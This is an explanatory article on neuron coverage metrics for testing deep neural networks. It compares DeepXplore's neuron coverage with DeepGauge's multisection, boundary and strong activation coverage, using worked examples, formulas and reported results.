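# Neuron coverage metrics for deep networks, from DeepXplore to DeepGauge

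## What is test coverage, and why was it carried over to neural networks?

Neuron coverage metrics measure how much of a neural network's internal activity a set of test inputs exercises. The idea comes from software testing, where code coverage is the share of a program's code that its tests run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first such metric, and *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) added several more. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) traced the earliest work in this area to 2017 and reviewed 89 papers published by April 2025.

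### Coverage in ordinary software

A tester can run a program on only a tiny part of its possible inputs. The inputs the tester chooses form a test suite. A coverage criterion specifies which parts of the program the tests should exercise and measures the share that they do. In statement coverage, these parts are the individual instructions. In branch coverage, they are the outcomes of each decision, so an `if` is fully covered only when the tests make its condition both true and false.

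```
def f(x):                  # x is a 32-bit whole number
    y = 2 * x
    if x == 0xdeadbeef:
        y = 0              # the fault
    return y
```

This function doubles its input, except that it wrongly returns 0 for 0xdeadbeef (3,735,928,559 in decimal), a constant that Pei and colleagues used in their illustration. A test with any other input, such as 7, passes after running three of the four statements and taking one of the two branches, which gives 75% statement coverage and 50% branch coverage. Only one value in about 4.3 billion reaches the faulty line, so a million random tests have roughly one chance in 4,300 of hitting it. A coverage report, however, lists the line as one that no test has run, and a tester can then choose the right input by hand. A test with 0xdeadbeef alone runs all four statements but takes only one of the two branches, so full statement coverage does not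 guarantee full branch coverage.

NASA, the US space agency, says it requires projects to measure coverage because the measurement identifies lines that the tests have missed. A test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs, so some safety standards require full coverage. Ma and colleagues report that ECSS-E-ST-40C, a standard of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), requires 100% statement coverage for software at two critical levels. They cite the 2009 edition; the current one, ECSS's *Space engineering Software* (2025), contains changes to the verification requirements and a new annex on code verification. NASA suggests 100% statement and branch coverage in its software handbook for software of classes A and B, the two highest.

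For safety-critical components, NASA goes further and requires full "modified condition/decision coverage" (MC/DC). The tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. For `if too_hot and valve_open`, for instance, two tests must differ only in the value of `too_hot` and give the decision different outcomes.

Tests with full coverage can still miss many faults. Suppose the second line of the example should have read `y = x * x`. A test with the input 2 runs the faulty line, gets the right answer, 4, and passes. The criterion only checks that the statement ran. It also doesn't account for code that the programmer forgot to write.

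Testing researchers disagree about whether test suites with higher coverage also detect more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. They planted small artificial faults, known as mutants, for example by negating a condition, and measured the share that each suite caught. When they pooled suites of all sizes, coverage and detection rose together in most of the programs. But larger suites both cover more code and catch more faults, and the correlation was weaker among suites of equal size. For Joda Time, a date library, the rank correlation (1 if two orderings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated) fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46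 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the type of coverage. Stricter coverage criteria were hardly better than statement coverage at predicting fault detection. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful warning, but that high coverage does not indicate a good suite. They added that the US aviation standard DO-178B, which requires MC/DC for the most critical airborne software, may raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

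At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues (2014) reported nearly the opposite in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*. They compared hundreds of open-source projects with one another, because a developer usually has one suite and wants to know how good it is. Statement coverage was a better predictor of the share of mutants caught than branch or path coverage, and suite size added nothing to the prediction.

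Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and five colleagues (2020) tried to resolve the conflict in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. They objected to drawing random suites of a fixed size, because neither developers nor test-generating tools build suites that way. They added that size and coverage are so closely linked that holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. In an experiment with 231 real faults, they built suites one test at a time, adding a test only if it raised coverage. On average, these suites found more faults than random suites of the same size. But when they cut suites that had caught a fault down to smaller ones that still reached full coverage, many of the smaller suites missed it. On this evidence, coverage is a sound guide to which test to add next, but the case for using it to grade a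 finished suite is weaker.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. Its computing units, called neurons, are arranged in an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. Each neuron after the input layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products (usually together with a constant) and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, with weights 0.5 and −1, and no constant. The inputs 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The inputs 1 and 1 give −0.5, so the neuron outputs 0, which adds nothing to the sums in the next layer.

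Networks for images mostly contain convolutional layers. In such a layer, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the image and performs the same calculation at every position, producing a grid of outputs called a channel. One channel might have high values wherever the image contains a vertical edge. Papers on neuron coverage often count a whole channel as a single neuron, so their totals can be smaller than readers familiar with these networks would expect. The fifteen networks that Pei and colleagues tested ranged from 52 neurons in LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, to 94,059 in ResNet50, which classifies photographs.

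Developers choose the number and size of a network's layers, but a training procedure sets the weights. It adjusts them little by little to reduce the error on the training data, a collection of examples with known answers. For the handwritten digits, the training data was 60,000 labelled images from MNIST. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set held back from training, which in MNIST is another 10,000 images. LeNet-5, a larger relative of LeNet-1, scored 98.96% on this test set when Pei and colleagues trained it.

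That figure is an average over inputs much like the training data, and a network can score well on it and still make absurd mistakes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Typically, an attack algorithm uses the network's weights to calculate how changing each pixel would shift the output, then nudges the pixels towards a wrong label. The altered picture looks the same to a person. Cruder changes can also cause errors, as in a road scene shown by Pei and colleagues, where a steering network of Nvidia's DAVE-2 design correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Ma and colleagues regard such errors as the counterpart of logic bugs in a program, and they used four attack algorithms to generate adversarial examples in bulk for their experiments.

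### From statements to neurons

Statement coverage gives no useful information about a network. Stripped to its essentials, the code of a small one looks like this, with `@` for the step that multiplies inputs by weights and adds them up:

```
def network(x):
    h = relu(W1 @ x)       # W1 and W2 are tables of weights
    return W2 @ h
```

Every input runs both lines, whether or not the answer is correct. If someone replaced all the weights with random numbers, the network would be worthless, but a single test would still reach 100% coverage. Branch coverage has the same problem, because the only decision is whether a value inside ReLU is negative, and a single ordinary image will usually produce both negative and positive values. When Pei and colleagues tested fifteen real networks, ten randomly picked inputs ran every line of each network's code but activated only a minority of its neurons.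 The difference between a good network and a bad one is in the values of `W1` and `W2`, which code coverage does not measure.

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring a network's test coverage by counting neurons, as testers of ordinary programs count statements. Each neuron uses the outputs of earlier neurons and passes on its own, much as a statement in a program uses the results of earlier statements. The researchers granted that a network has no explicit branches. A program can skip a statement, but every neuron computes an output for every input, and only the size of that output varies. The lower the output, the less it influences later neurons, and an output of zero has no influence. They therefore treated a neuron with a high output as the counterpart of a statement that has run, and defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one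 test input.

DeepXplore gives the example of a toy network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. Suppose the network labels a face with a red nose as a car. Random photographs will almost never expose the error, since few faces have red noses, but a picture of a clown would. The clown picture corresponds to the value 0xdeadbeef in the program. The parallel is imperfect, because a test suite can activate both neurons with a red car and an ordinary face, without including a clown. DeepXplore itself notes that a neuron cannot always be matched to a particular object or property, and researchers still dispute whether neurons are the right things to count.

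The reasoning behind the count also came from software testing. Ma and colleagues explain that a criterion groups the possible inputs by the internal state they produce, and that tests from many groups should have a better chance of finding different defects than the same number of tests from one group. This only works for a network if different patterns of neuron output go with different behaviour, and in particular with different mistakes.

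DeepGauge still measures coverage by neuron but changes what counts as covering one. With a single threshold, a neuron is either covered or not, however widely its output varies above or below that threshold. DeepGauge instead records each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data, then measures how much of that range the tests reach and how often they go beyond it. Ma and colleagues expected faults both inside and outside this range, and found that the usual test sets seldom leave it.

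## How does DeepXplore define and compute neuron coverage?

DeepXplore counts a neuron as activated by an input if the neuron's output is above a threshold t set by the tester. Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. Pei and colleagues give the example of a toy network for cars and faces with eight neurons. A picture of a red car gives five of them an output above 0, so at t = 0 the picture alone covers 5/8 of the neurons, or 62.5%.

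### The formula and a slip in it

Let N be the set of all neurons in the network, T the test suite and out(n, x) the output of neuron n on test x. Then

```
NC(T, t) = |{ n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T }| / |N|
```

where the vertical bars stand for the number of members in a set.

The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all x" (∀x ∈ T) where the formula above has "for at least one x". Taken literally, the paper's version gives the share of neurons that every test activates. Adding a test could never raise this share, and would lower it if the new test left inactive a neuron that all the earlier tests had activated. An empty test suite would get the maximum score of 100%, because it contains no test that leaves a neuron inactive.

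The rest of the paper makes the intended meaning clear. In describing their experiments, Pei and colleagues count a neuron only if its output exceeds the threshold "for at least one input", and their results fit this definition. Ten random images from the MNIST test set covered 32.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1, and all 10,000 images covered 57.7%. Under the literal formula, the full set could not have scored higher than ten of its images at the same threshold.

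*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) repeats DeepXplore's formula with "for all", so anyone who programs the metric from either paper's formula alone will measure the wrong thing. Working code follows the intended meaning, which requires only one input to activate a neuron. For example, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, a tool for testing driving networks, keeps a table with one true-or-false entry per neuron. Each entry starts as false, becomes true when a test first activates the neuron, and stays true. Two of DeepTest's four authors, Kexin Pei and Suman Jana, also worked on DeepXplore. MathWorks' *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning Networks*, a MATLAB implementation based on DeepXplore, also requires activation on only one input.

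### From outputs to a score

To compute the score, a program runs every test through the network, records what each neuron outputs, compares the outputs with t and collects the neurons that exceed it:

```
covered = set()
for x in tests:
    for layer in layers:
        out = outputs(layer, x)            # one number per neuron
        if use_scaling:
            out = scale(out)               # see "Layer scaling"
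        for i, value in enumerate(out):
            if value > t:
                covered.add((layer, i))    # a set ignores repeats
nc = len(covered) / number_of_neurons
```

DeepXplore needs the outputs of the hidden layers to compute neuron coverage, so a user who can only query a network through an online service cannot compute it.

Consider a network with five neurons, three in layer A (a1, a2, a3) and two in layer B (b1, b2). Three tests give these outputs:

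| Test | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| x2 | 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| x3 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

At t = 0, tests x1 and x3 each activate a1, a3 and b1, and x2 activates those three neurons and b2. Together the tests cover four of the five neurons, so NC is 4/5. The literal "for all" formula would give 3/5, because b2 is active only on x2.

Test x2 alone reaches 4/5 coverage. Adding x1 and x3 doesn't change this, even though a1's output on x3 is twice its output on x2, because the metric doesn't count how often a neuron is active or how far its output exceeds the threshold. Neuron a2 is never active, and these tests can't show whether another input would activate it or whether its output is zero for every input. If its output is always zero, no test suite could reach 100% coverage, much as no suite can reach full statement coverage of a program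 with unreachable code.

A new test therefore raises the score only by the neurons that earlier tests missed. Pei and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of images on LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons on average. In 100 pairs of the same digit, the two images shared an average of 74 activated neurons, so a pair covered about 94. In 100 pairs of different digits, they shared only 46, so a pair covered about 121.

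### Layer scaling

Outputs can be much larger in one layer than in another. In a hidden layer they might run up to 12, while in the last layer of a classifier, where the outputs are often probabilities, none can exceed 1. A threshold of 2 would be easy to pass in the hidden layer and impossible to pass in the last one. For networks whose intermediate and final layers have different ranges, Pei and colleagues rescale the outputs to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them with t:

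```
scaled = (out - min) / (max - min)
```

Here min and max are the lowest and highest outputs in the same layer on the same test. On x2, for instance, the outputs in layer A run from 0 to 6, so a3's output of 2.5 becomes 2.5/6, or about 0.42. The whole table becomes:

| Test | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

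At t = 0, the three tests now cover only a1, a3 and b1, so NC is 3/5. At t = 0.5, they no longer cover a3 either, and NC falls to 2/5.

Neuron b2 no longer counts because the formula scales the lowest output in a layer to 0, whatever its original size. On x2, b2 outputs 1 and b1 outputs 3, so b2's scaled output is (1 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0. It would still be 0 if b2's original output were 2.9. In a layer of two neurons, the lower output always becomes 0 and the higher one 1, so b2 can count only on a test where its output is higher than b1's.

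At t = 0, scaling rarely stops a neuron with a positive output from counting as activated in a large ReLU layer, because at least one neuron in such a layer outputs 0 on most inputs. The minimum is then 0, and every positive output stays positive after scaling. The neuron with the lowest output is excluded only when every neuron in the layer has a positive output, as in layer B on x2.

At higher thresholds, scaling makes each neuron's coverage depend on the other neurons in its layer. a3 has its highest output, 3, on x3, but a1 outputs 12 on that test, so a3 scales to 0.25. On x2, a3 outputs 2.5 and a1 outputs only 6, so a3 scales to 0.42. With t = 0.4, x2 would cover a3 and x3 would not, although a3's output is higher on x3.

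Scaling also discards the overall strength of a layer's response. Outputs of 0.004, 0 and 0.001 have the same scaled values as outputs of 4, 0 and 1, so an input that barely affects the layer can produce as much coverage as one that affects it strongly. In layers that do not use ReLU, negative outputs can also count. If three neurons output −5, −2 and −4, their scaled outputs are 0, 1 and 0.33, so two of them pass a threshold of 0 that none would pass without scaling.

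If all the outputs in a layer are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. The *DeepTest* code then sets the scaled outputs to 0, so the test covers no neurons in that layer. A layer with a single neuron always has equal outputs, so its neuron is never covered. Networks that predict a steering angle typically end in such a layer. Harel-Canada and colleagues explain the metric with an example that fits this behaviour. Its network has five hidden neurons and one output neuron, and coverage is 4/6 at t = 0 and 1/6 at t = 0.75. The weakest hidden neuron scales to 0, and the output neuron is apparently included in the total but never covered.

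Harel-Canada and colleagues include scaling in the definition of out(n, x), while Pei and colleagues scale only where the ranges differ. As a result, "neuron coverage at t = 0" can refer to different quantities in two papers, even for the same network and tests, such as the 4/5 and the 3/5 in the example.

### What counts as a neuron

The formula also doesn't specify what counts as a neuron in N. In a convolutional layer, a tester could count each channel as one neuron or each position in the channel's grid as a separate neuron.

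DeepXplore counts each channel in a convolutional or pooling layer as one neuron. The paper does not state this explicitly, but its reported totals match this method. VGG-19, a widely used network for classifying photographs, has 5,504 channels in its convolutional layers. Its five pooling layers, which shrink each channel by keeping only the largest value in every block of four positions, have another 1,472. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and they contain 9,192 neurons. These add up to 16,168, exactly the total reported for VGG-19. The same calculation for VGG-16, a slightly smaller network, also gives the reported total (4,224 + 1,472 + 9,192 = 14,888). Counting every position in the convolutional layers separately would give VGG-19 almost 15 million neurons for a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels.

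This way of counting gives some parts of the network more weight than others. A pooling channel is a reduced copy of the convolutional channel before it, so 1,472 of VGG-19's channels in effect count twice. The three fully connected layers contribute 57% of the neurons, even though the network also has sixteen convolutional layers.

Testers also have to decide which layers to include, and Pei and colleagues did not always include the same ones. When they timed how long DeepXplore took to generate tests with 100% coverage, they left out the fully connected layers of the image and driving networks because some neurons in those layers are very hard to activate. For VGG-19, "100%" therefore meant at most 6,976 of the 16,168 neurons. The *DeepTest* code skips both pooling and fully connected layers by default, which would leave only the 5,504 convolutional channels in VGG-19.

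If each channel counts as one neuron, a program must reduce the channel's values to a single number before comparing it with the threshold t. ARiSE-Lab's code first scales the whole layer, using the lowest and highest values across all its channels and positions. It then averages each channel over all its positions and checks whether the average exceeds t. MathWorks describes the same rescaling and spatial averaging in its implementation of DeepXplore's metric. In MindSpore's library for testing the security of neural networks, the coverage table also has one entry per channel (*Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics*).

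A small case shows what averaging does. Suppose that a layer has two channels with four positions each:

| | Original outputs | Scaled outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Channel 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.125 |

Both channels count as covered at t = 0, but neither does at t = 0.5, even though channel 1 contains the highest value in the layer. If each position were a neuron, one of the eight would be covered at t = 0.5. Averaging favours channels that respond across the whole picture, such as one that detects a common texture. A channel that detects noses might respond at only four positions in a 14 by 14 grid. Even if all four had the highest value in the layer and the rest were 0, the average would be about 0.02.

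Harel-Canada and colleagues counted positions instead. They report 532,490 neurons for a ResNet with 56 layers that classifies small photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. That total matches a count of every position:

| Layers | Channels per layer | Grid | Positions in total | Channels in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 16 | 32 × 32 | 311,296 | 304 |
| 18 | 32 | 16 × 16 | 147,456 | 576 |
| 18 | 64 | 8 × 8 | 73,728 | 1,152 |
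| Output layer | – | – | 10 | 10 |
| Sum | | | 532,490 | 2,042 |

The network would have about 2,042 neurons by Pei and colleagues' method of counting. The two groups also tested two of the same DAVE-2 driving networks. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in each, while Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669, 53 times as many.

There are reasonable arguments for counting neurons by channel and for counting them by position. A filter performs the same calculation everywhere in the image, so it makes sense to count it once, as a tester would count a function that a program calls many times. But a network may handle a pedestrian at the edge of the picture differently from one in the middle, and counting by channel doesn't show whether the tests included both. Counting by position distorts the score in another way, by giving most weight to the early layers, where the grids are largest. The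 first 19 layers of the ResNet contain 58% of its positions but only 15% of its channels. Scores from the two counts are not directly comparable, even when both are 60%.

### Comparison with line coverage

Pei and colleagues ran their comparison with code coverage on the Python code used to train and test each network, with ten random inputs and t = 0.75 for NC. Line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, was 100% for all fifteen networks, while NC never exceeded 33.1%:

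| Task | Networks | Neurons | NC of ten random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 52; 148; 268 | 32.7%; 33.1%; 25.7% |
| Photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 14,888; 16,168; 94,059 | 1.5%; 1.1%; 0.3% |
| Steering | Three versions of DAVE-2 | 1,560; 1,560; 844 | 2.5%; 3.1%; 3.9% |
| Malware in PDF files | Three fully connected networks | 402; 602; 802 | 19.8%; 17.3%; 17.3% |
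| Malware in Android apps | Three fully connected networks | 402; 102; 212 | 16.8%; 10%; 28.6% |

Some of these percentages do not quite match the neuron totals. No whole number of neurons out of 402 gives 19.8% or 16.8%, and none out of 212 gives 28.6%. All three are possible if each total is two lower, so Pei and colleagues may have left out each malware network's two output neurons. The percentages could also be averages over several draws of ten inputs.

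For most of the networks, a single random input ran all the code but had an NC below 10%. Unlike NC, line coverage therefore cannot distinguish a suite of one input from a suite of thousands. Pei and colleagues went further and concluded that NC is a significantly better measure of how comprehensive the tests are, which the experiment supports only in part. Many other quantities would also have stayed well below their maximum after ten inputs. One example is the share of all possible pixel values that the images contain, which would be a poor measure of how well a network has been tested. To show that NC measures thoroughness, an experiment would have to check whether suites with higher NC reveal more faults.

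The size of the gap also depends on t, since more neurons pass a lower threshold. At 0.75, a neuron in a scaled layer counts as covered only if its output is at least three quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest in the layer. If DeepXplore averages channels as *DeepTest* does, the threshold is even harder for a convolutional channel to reach, because its average over the whole picture has to come that close to the highest value at any single position. This may partly explain why ten photographs covered only about 280 of ResNet50's 94,059 neurons.

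Neuron coverage rises with more inputs, but at different rates for different networks. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered 30 neurons in LeNet-1 (57.7%), 113 in LeNet-4 (76.4%) and 224 in LeNet-5 (83.6%). LeNet-5 had the highest coverage of the three on the full set, but the lowest with ten images. Since all three networks received the same 10,000 images, the gap between LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 on the full set comes from the networks and how their neurons respond, not from a better test suite.

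On the PDF malware networks, the full test set of 10,000 documents reached 100% NC. Each network misclassified between 353 and 385 of those documents, based on reported accuracies of 96.15% to 96.47%. NC at that threshold could not guide a search for further errors, because no additional document could raise the score.

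## How do k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage use the training data?

NC compares every neuron with the same threshold, although neurons differ widely in their usual outputs. Ma and colleagues found that some neurons have a high average output and vary little, while others have a low average output and vary a lot. Suppose neuron p always outputs between 5 and 5.2, and neuron q between 0 and 0.1. At t = 0.5 without layer scaling, every input covers p and no input covers q, so the choice of tests does not affect either neuron's coverage.

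Layer scaling creates a different problem because its minimum and maximum change with every input. A scaled value of 0.3 can therefore stand for a different original output on every test. As with a3 on x2 and x3, the scaled values no longer show which input made a neuron respond more strongly. Ma and colleagues consider that comparison very important.

Three of DeepGauge's metrics, k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), compare a neuron's output with the range of that neuron's outputs on the training data. DeepGauge drops both the common threshold and the scaling.

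### Profiling

To find these ranges, a program runs the training data through the finished network and keeps two numbers for each neuron:

```
for x in training_data:
    for n in neurons:
        low[n]  = min(low[n],  out(n, x))
        high[n] = max(high[n], out(n, x))
```

For the LeNet networks, Ma and colleagues profiled neuron outputs on all 60,000 MNIST training images, without using the labels. They report the same neuron totals as DeepXplore, so each channel in a convolutional layer apparently has a single recorded minimum and maximum.

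Ma and colleagues call the range from low to high the neuron's major function region, and the values outside it the corner-case region. They reason that the training data determine the weights, so a neuron's outputs on those data should show what it normally does. Ideally, the major function region would contain the outputs that such data often produce, and the corner-case region those that they rarely produce. But estimating every neuron's output distribution accurately would take too much computation in a large network, so they used only the lowest and highest values. As a result, an output counts as a corner case only if it never occurred in profiling, and an output that a single training image produced still belongs to the major function region.

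Some later papers describe the procedure differently. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) says that the bounds come from the training process, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) also mentions statistics from the training process. Taken literally, these descriptions would give different ranges, because the weights change during training and many of the recorded outputs would come from earlier, worse versions of the network.

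Ma and colleagues also apply the two terms to whole inputs. An input lies in the major function region if every neuron stays within its range, and is a corner case otherwise. In ResNet50, one neuron out of 94,059 is enough to make an input a corner case, so the classification shows little about how unusual an input is. The three metrics count what happens at each neuron separately and don't use this classification.

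### k-multisection neuron coverage

KMNC measures how much of the profiled ranges the tests reach. It divides each neuron's range into k sections of equal width and counts the sections that contain an output on at least one test:

```
KMNC(T, k) = (sum of c(n) over all n ∈ N) / (k × |N|)

c(n) = number of sections of n's range that contain
       out(n, x) for at least one x ∈ T
```

There are k sections for each of the |N| neurons, so k × |N| is the highest possible count.

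Suppose that profiling the example network gave a range of 0 to 10 for a1 and 0 to 4 for each of the other four neurons. With k = 2, the sections of a1 run from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10, and those of the other neurons from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4. The tests reach these sections:

| Test | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | New sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 (lower) | 0 (lower) | 1 (lower) | 2.5 (upper) | 0 (lower) | 5 |
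| x2 | 6 (upper) | 0 (lower) | 2.5 (upper) | 3 (upper) | 1 (lower) | 2 |
| x3 | 12 (outside) | 0 (lower) | 3 (upper) | 1 (lower) | 0 (lower) | 1 |

Together they cover eight of the ten sections, so KMNC is 8/10. The two missing sections are the upper halves of a2 and b2. NC could not show whether any input would activate a2, but the profile shows that some training input gave it an output of 4, so the neuron can activate and the tests have failed to activate it.

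Test x3 is a corner-case input because a1's output of 12 lies above its range. The test still adds a section to KMNC, the lower half of b1's range. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), a study on testing the models behind neurostimulation devices, points out that KMNC ignores only the individual values outside a range.

A single test gives each neuron one output, so it covers at most one of that neuron's k sections. Its KMNC cannot exceed 1/k, and a suite needs at least k tests to reach 100%. Feng and colleagues note that almost all single tests have the same KMNC, because few inputs push any neuron out of its range. Testers can therefore use KMNC to compare suites, but it is little help in ranking individual tests.

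*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) uses a stricter version of multisection coverage, which counts a neuron only if the tests reach all its sections. In the example, the tests reach all the sections of a1, a3 and b1, so coverage would be 3/5 instead of 8/10.

The definition also doesn't cover neurons that output 0 on every training input. Such a neuron's range has zero width and can't be divided, so the implementer must decide whether to give it k sections, one or none.

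### Boundary and strong activation coverage

NBC and SNAC count outputs outside the profiled range. Both use the set of neurons that some test pushes above their highest profiled output, and NBC also uses the set that some test pushes below their lowest:

```
Upper(T) = { n ∈ N : out(n, x) > high[n] for at least one x ∈ T }
Lower(T) = { n ∈ N : out(n, x) < low[n]  for at least one x ∈ T }

SNAC(T) = |Upper(T)| / |N|
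NBC(T)  = (|Upper(T)| + |Lower(T)|) / (2 × |N|)
```

SNAC divides by the number of neurons, and NBC divides by twice that number because each neuron has one corner-case region above its range and one below. In the example, only a1 leaves its range, on x3, so SNAC is 1/5 and NBC is 1/10. Both scores would be the same whether a1 output 10.1 or 1,000.

Splitting the fraction for NBC shows how the two scores are related:

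```
NBC = (|Upper| / |N| + |Lower| / |N|) / 2
    = (SNAC + share of neurons pushed below their range) / 2
```

NBC is therefore the average of SNAC and its counterpart for low outputs, so the share of neurons pushed below their range is 2 × NBC − SNAC.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) and the survey by Huang and colleagues define neuron boundary coverage by the upper bound alone, which makes it the same as DeepGauge's strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC).

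### The lower bound of a ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron cannot output less than zero. If its lowest output in profiling was zero, no test can reach the lower of its two corner-case regions. If this is true of z neurons, NBC cannot exceed 1 − z/(2 × |N|). In the example network, all five profiled minimums are zero. If all five neurons use ReLU, NBC is always half of SNAC, so it cannot exceed 50% and adds no information beyond SNAC.

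How many neurons this affects depends on the network and on how a program computes their outputs. A ReLU neuron in a fully connected layer is likely to output zero on at least one of 60,000 training images. The average of a convolutional channel is zero only if every position is zero, so a channel that responds somewhere in every training image has a minimum above zero, and a test input can still produce a value below it.

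The scores that Ma and colleagues report for ordinary test sets mostly show this imbalance. The last column follows from the formula above:

| Network | SNAC | NBC | Neurons pushed below their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 38.5% | 43.3% | 48.1% |
| LeNet-4 | 13.5% | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| LeNet-5 | 14.9% | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| VGG-19 | 4.6% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| ResNet50 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

In LeNet-4, which has 148 neurons, the MNIST test images pushed 20 neurons above their training range and seven below it. In VGG-19, test images pushed over four times as many neurons above their range as below. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to ReLU, which they say could make the lower region much smaller than the upper one. If a ReLU neuron's minimum in training is zero, no output can fall in the lower region, because ReLU never outputs a negative value.

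LeNet-1 is the exception, with more neurons pushed below their range than above it. Ma and colleagues suggest that the network may be too simple to follow the pattern. The smaller gap for ResNet50 may come from how they counted neurons. They list 176 layers for this network rather than the 50 in its name, so they probably counted the steps before each ReLU separately, and those steps can have negative outputs.

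Lower bounds are easier to cross in networks where fewer outputs pass through ReLU. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured both scores on language models and found them almost equal. For Llama-2, NBC was 45.0% and SNAC was 45.1%, so by the NBC formula, tests also pushed about 45% of the neurons below their range. Three of the four kinds of output that Ren and colleagues count as neurons have no activation function, so they can be negative.

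In their version of the formula, Feng and colleagues include the bounds in the corner-case regions, so an output equal to the profiled minimum counts as a corner case. A ReLU neuron with a minimum of zero would then cover its lower region whenever it was inactive. In the example, a2 and b2 would count, and NBC would rise from 1/10 to 3/10 even though no output was unusually low. Feng and colleagues probably did not compute NBC this way, since their scores for LeNet-5 (8% NBC and 14% SNAC) are close to those of Ma and colleagues.

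Outputs with a fixed maximum have the same problem at the upper end. If a classifier gave a training image a probability that rounds to exactly 1 in floating point, no test can push that output neuron above its training range, so SNAC cannot reach 100% either.

### Does the training range mark normal behaviour?

All three metrics rest on the assumption that a neuron's range on the training data separates its normal behaviour from the unusual. Whether a test input falls outside that range depends partly on chance. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If both sets are random draws from the same source, the image that produces a neuron's highest output is equally likely to be any of the 70,000, so the chance that it is a test image is 10,000/70,000, or 14.3%. In that case, the test set pushes the neuron above its training range.

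An ordinary MNIST test set should therefore have a SNAC of about 14.3% on average, even if it contains nothing that the training data lacked. Ties lower the figure slightly, for example in neurons that output zero on every image. LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 score 13.5% and 14.9%, close to what chance would produce, so a SNAC of 15% on these two networks is not evidence that a test suite triggers unusual behaviour.

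The same calculation does not match the results for ImageNet, the collection of photographs used with VGG-19 and ResNet50. With 5,000 test images and more than 1.4 million training images, the SNAC expected by chance is below 0.4%, but both networks scored more than ten times that. The test images may differ from the training images in ways that affect these networks, or the profile may have covered only part of the training data. Ma and colleagues give the number of profiled images only for MNIST.

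Behaviour that is normal in this sense can still be incorrect. A network can make mistakes on its own training data, and the neuron outputs from those mistakes help set the ranges. Mistakes can also come from new combinations of ordinary outputs. For instance, a red-nosed face could leave DeepXplore's neurons for noses and for red within their ranges, so neither would add to NBC or SNAC.

### Do sections of equal width deserve equal weight?

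KMNC gives every section the same weight, although a neuron's outputs are rarely spread evenly over its range. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) plotted the outputs of one randomly chosen ResNet50 neuron over all the training images and found that most were close to zero. Suppose a neuron ranges from 0 to 10 but stays below 1 on 99% of the training images. Then 90% of its sections represent only 1% of the images. A test suite can therefore cover the common cases thoroughly and still have low KMNC, and to raise the score, a tester has to look for inputs that produce rare outputs.

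That could be an advantage if rare outputs went with untested behaviour. But the sections are equal slices of a range, and the definition doesn't connect their boundaries to changes in what the network does. For a1, outputs of 4.9 and 5.1 fall in different sections, while 0.1 and 4.9 share one. A larger k makes the sections narrower, but their boundaries are just as arbitrary.

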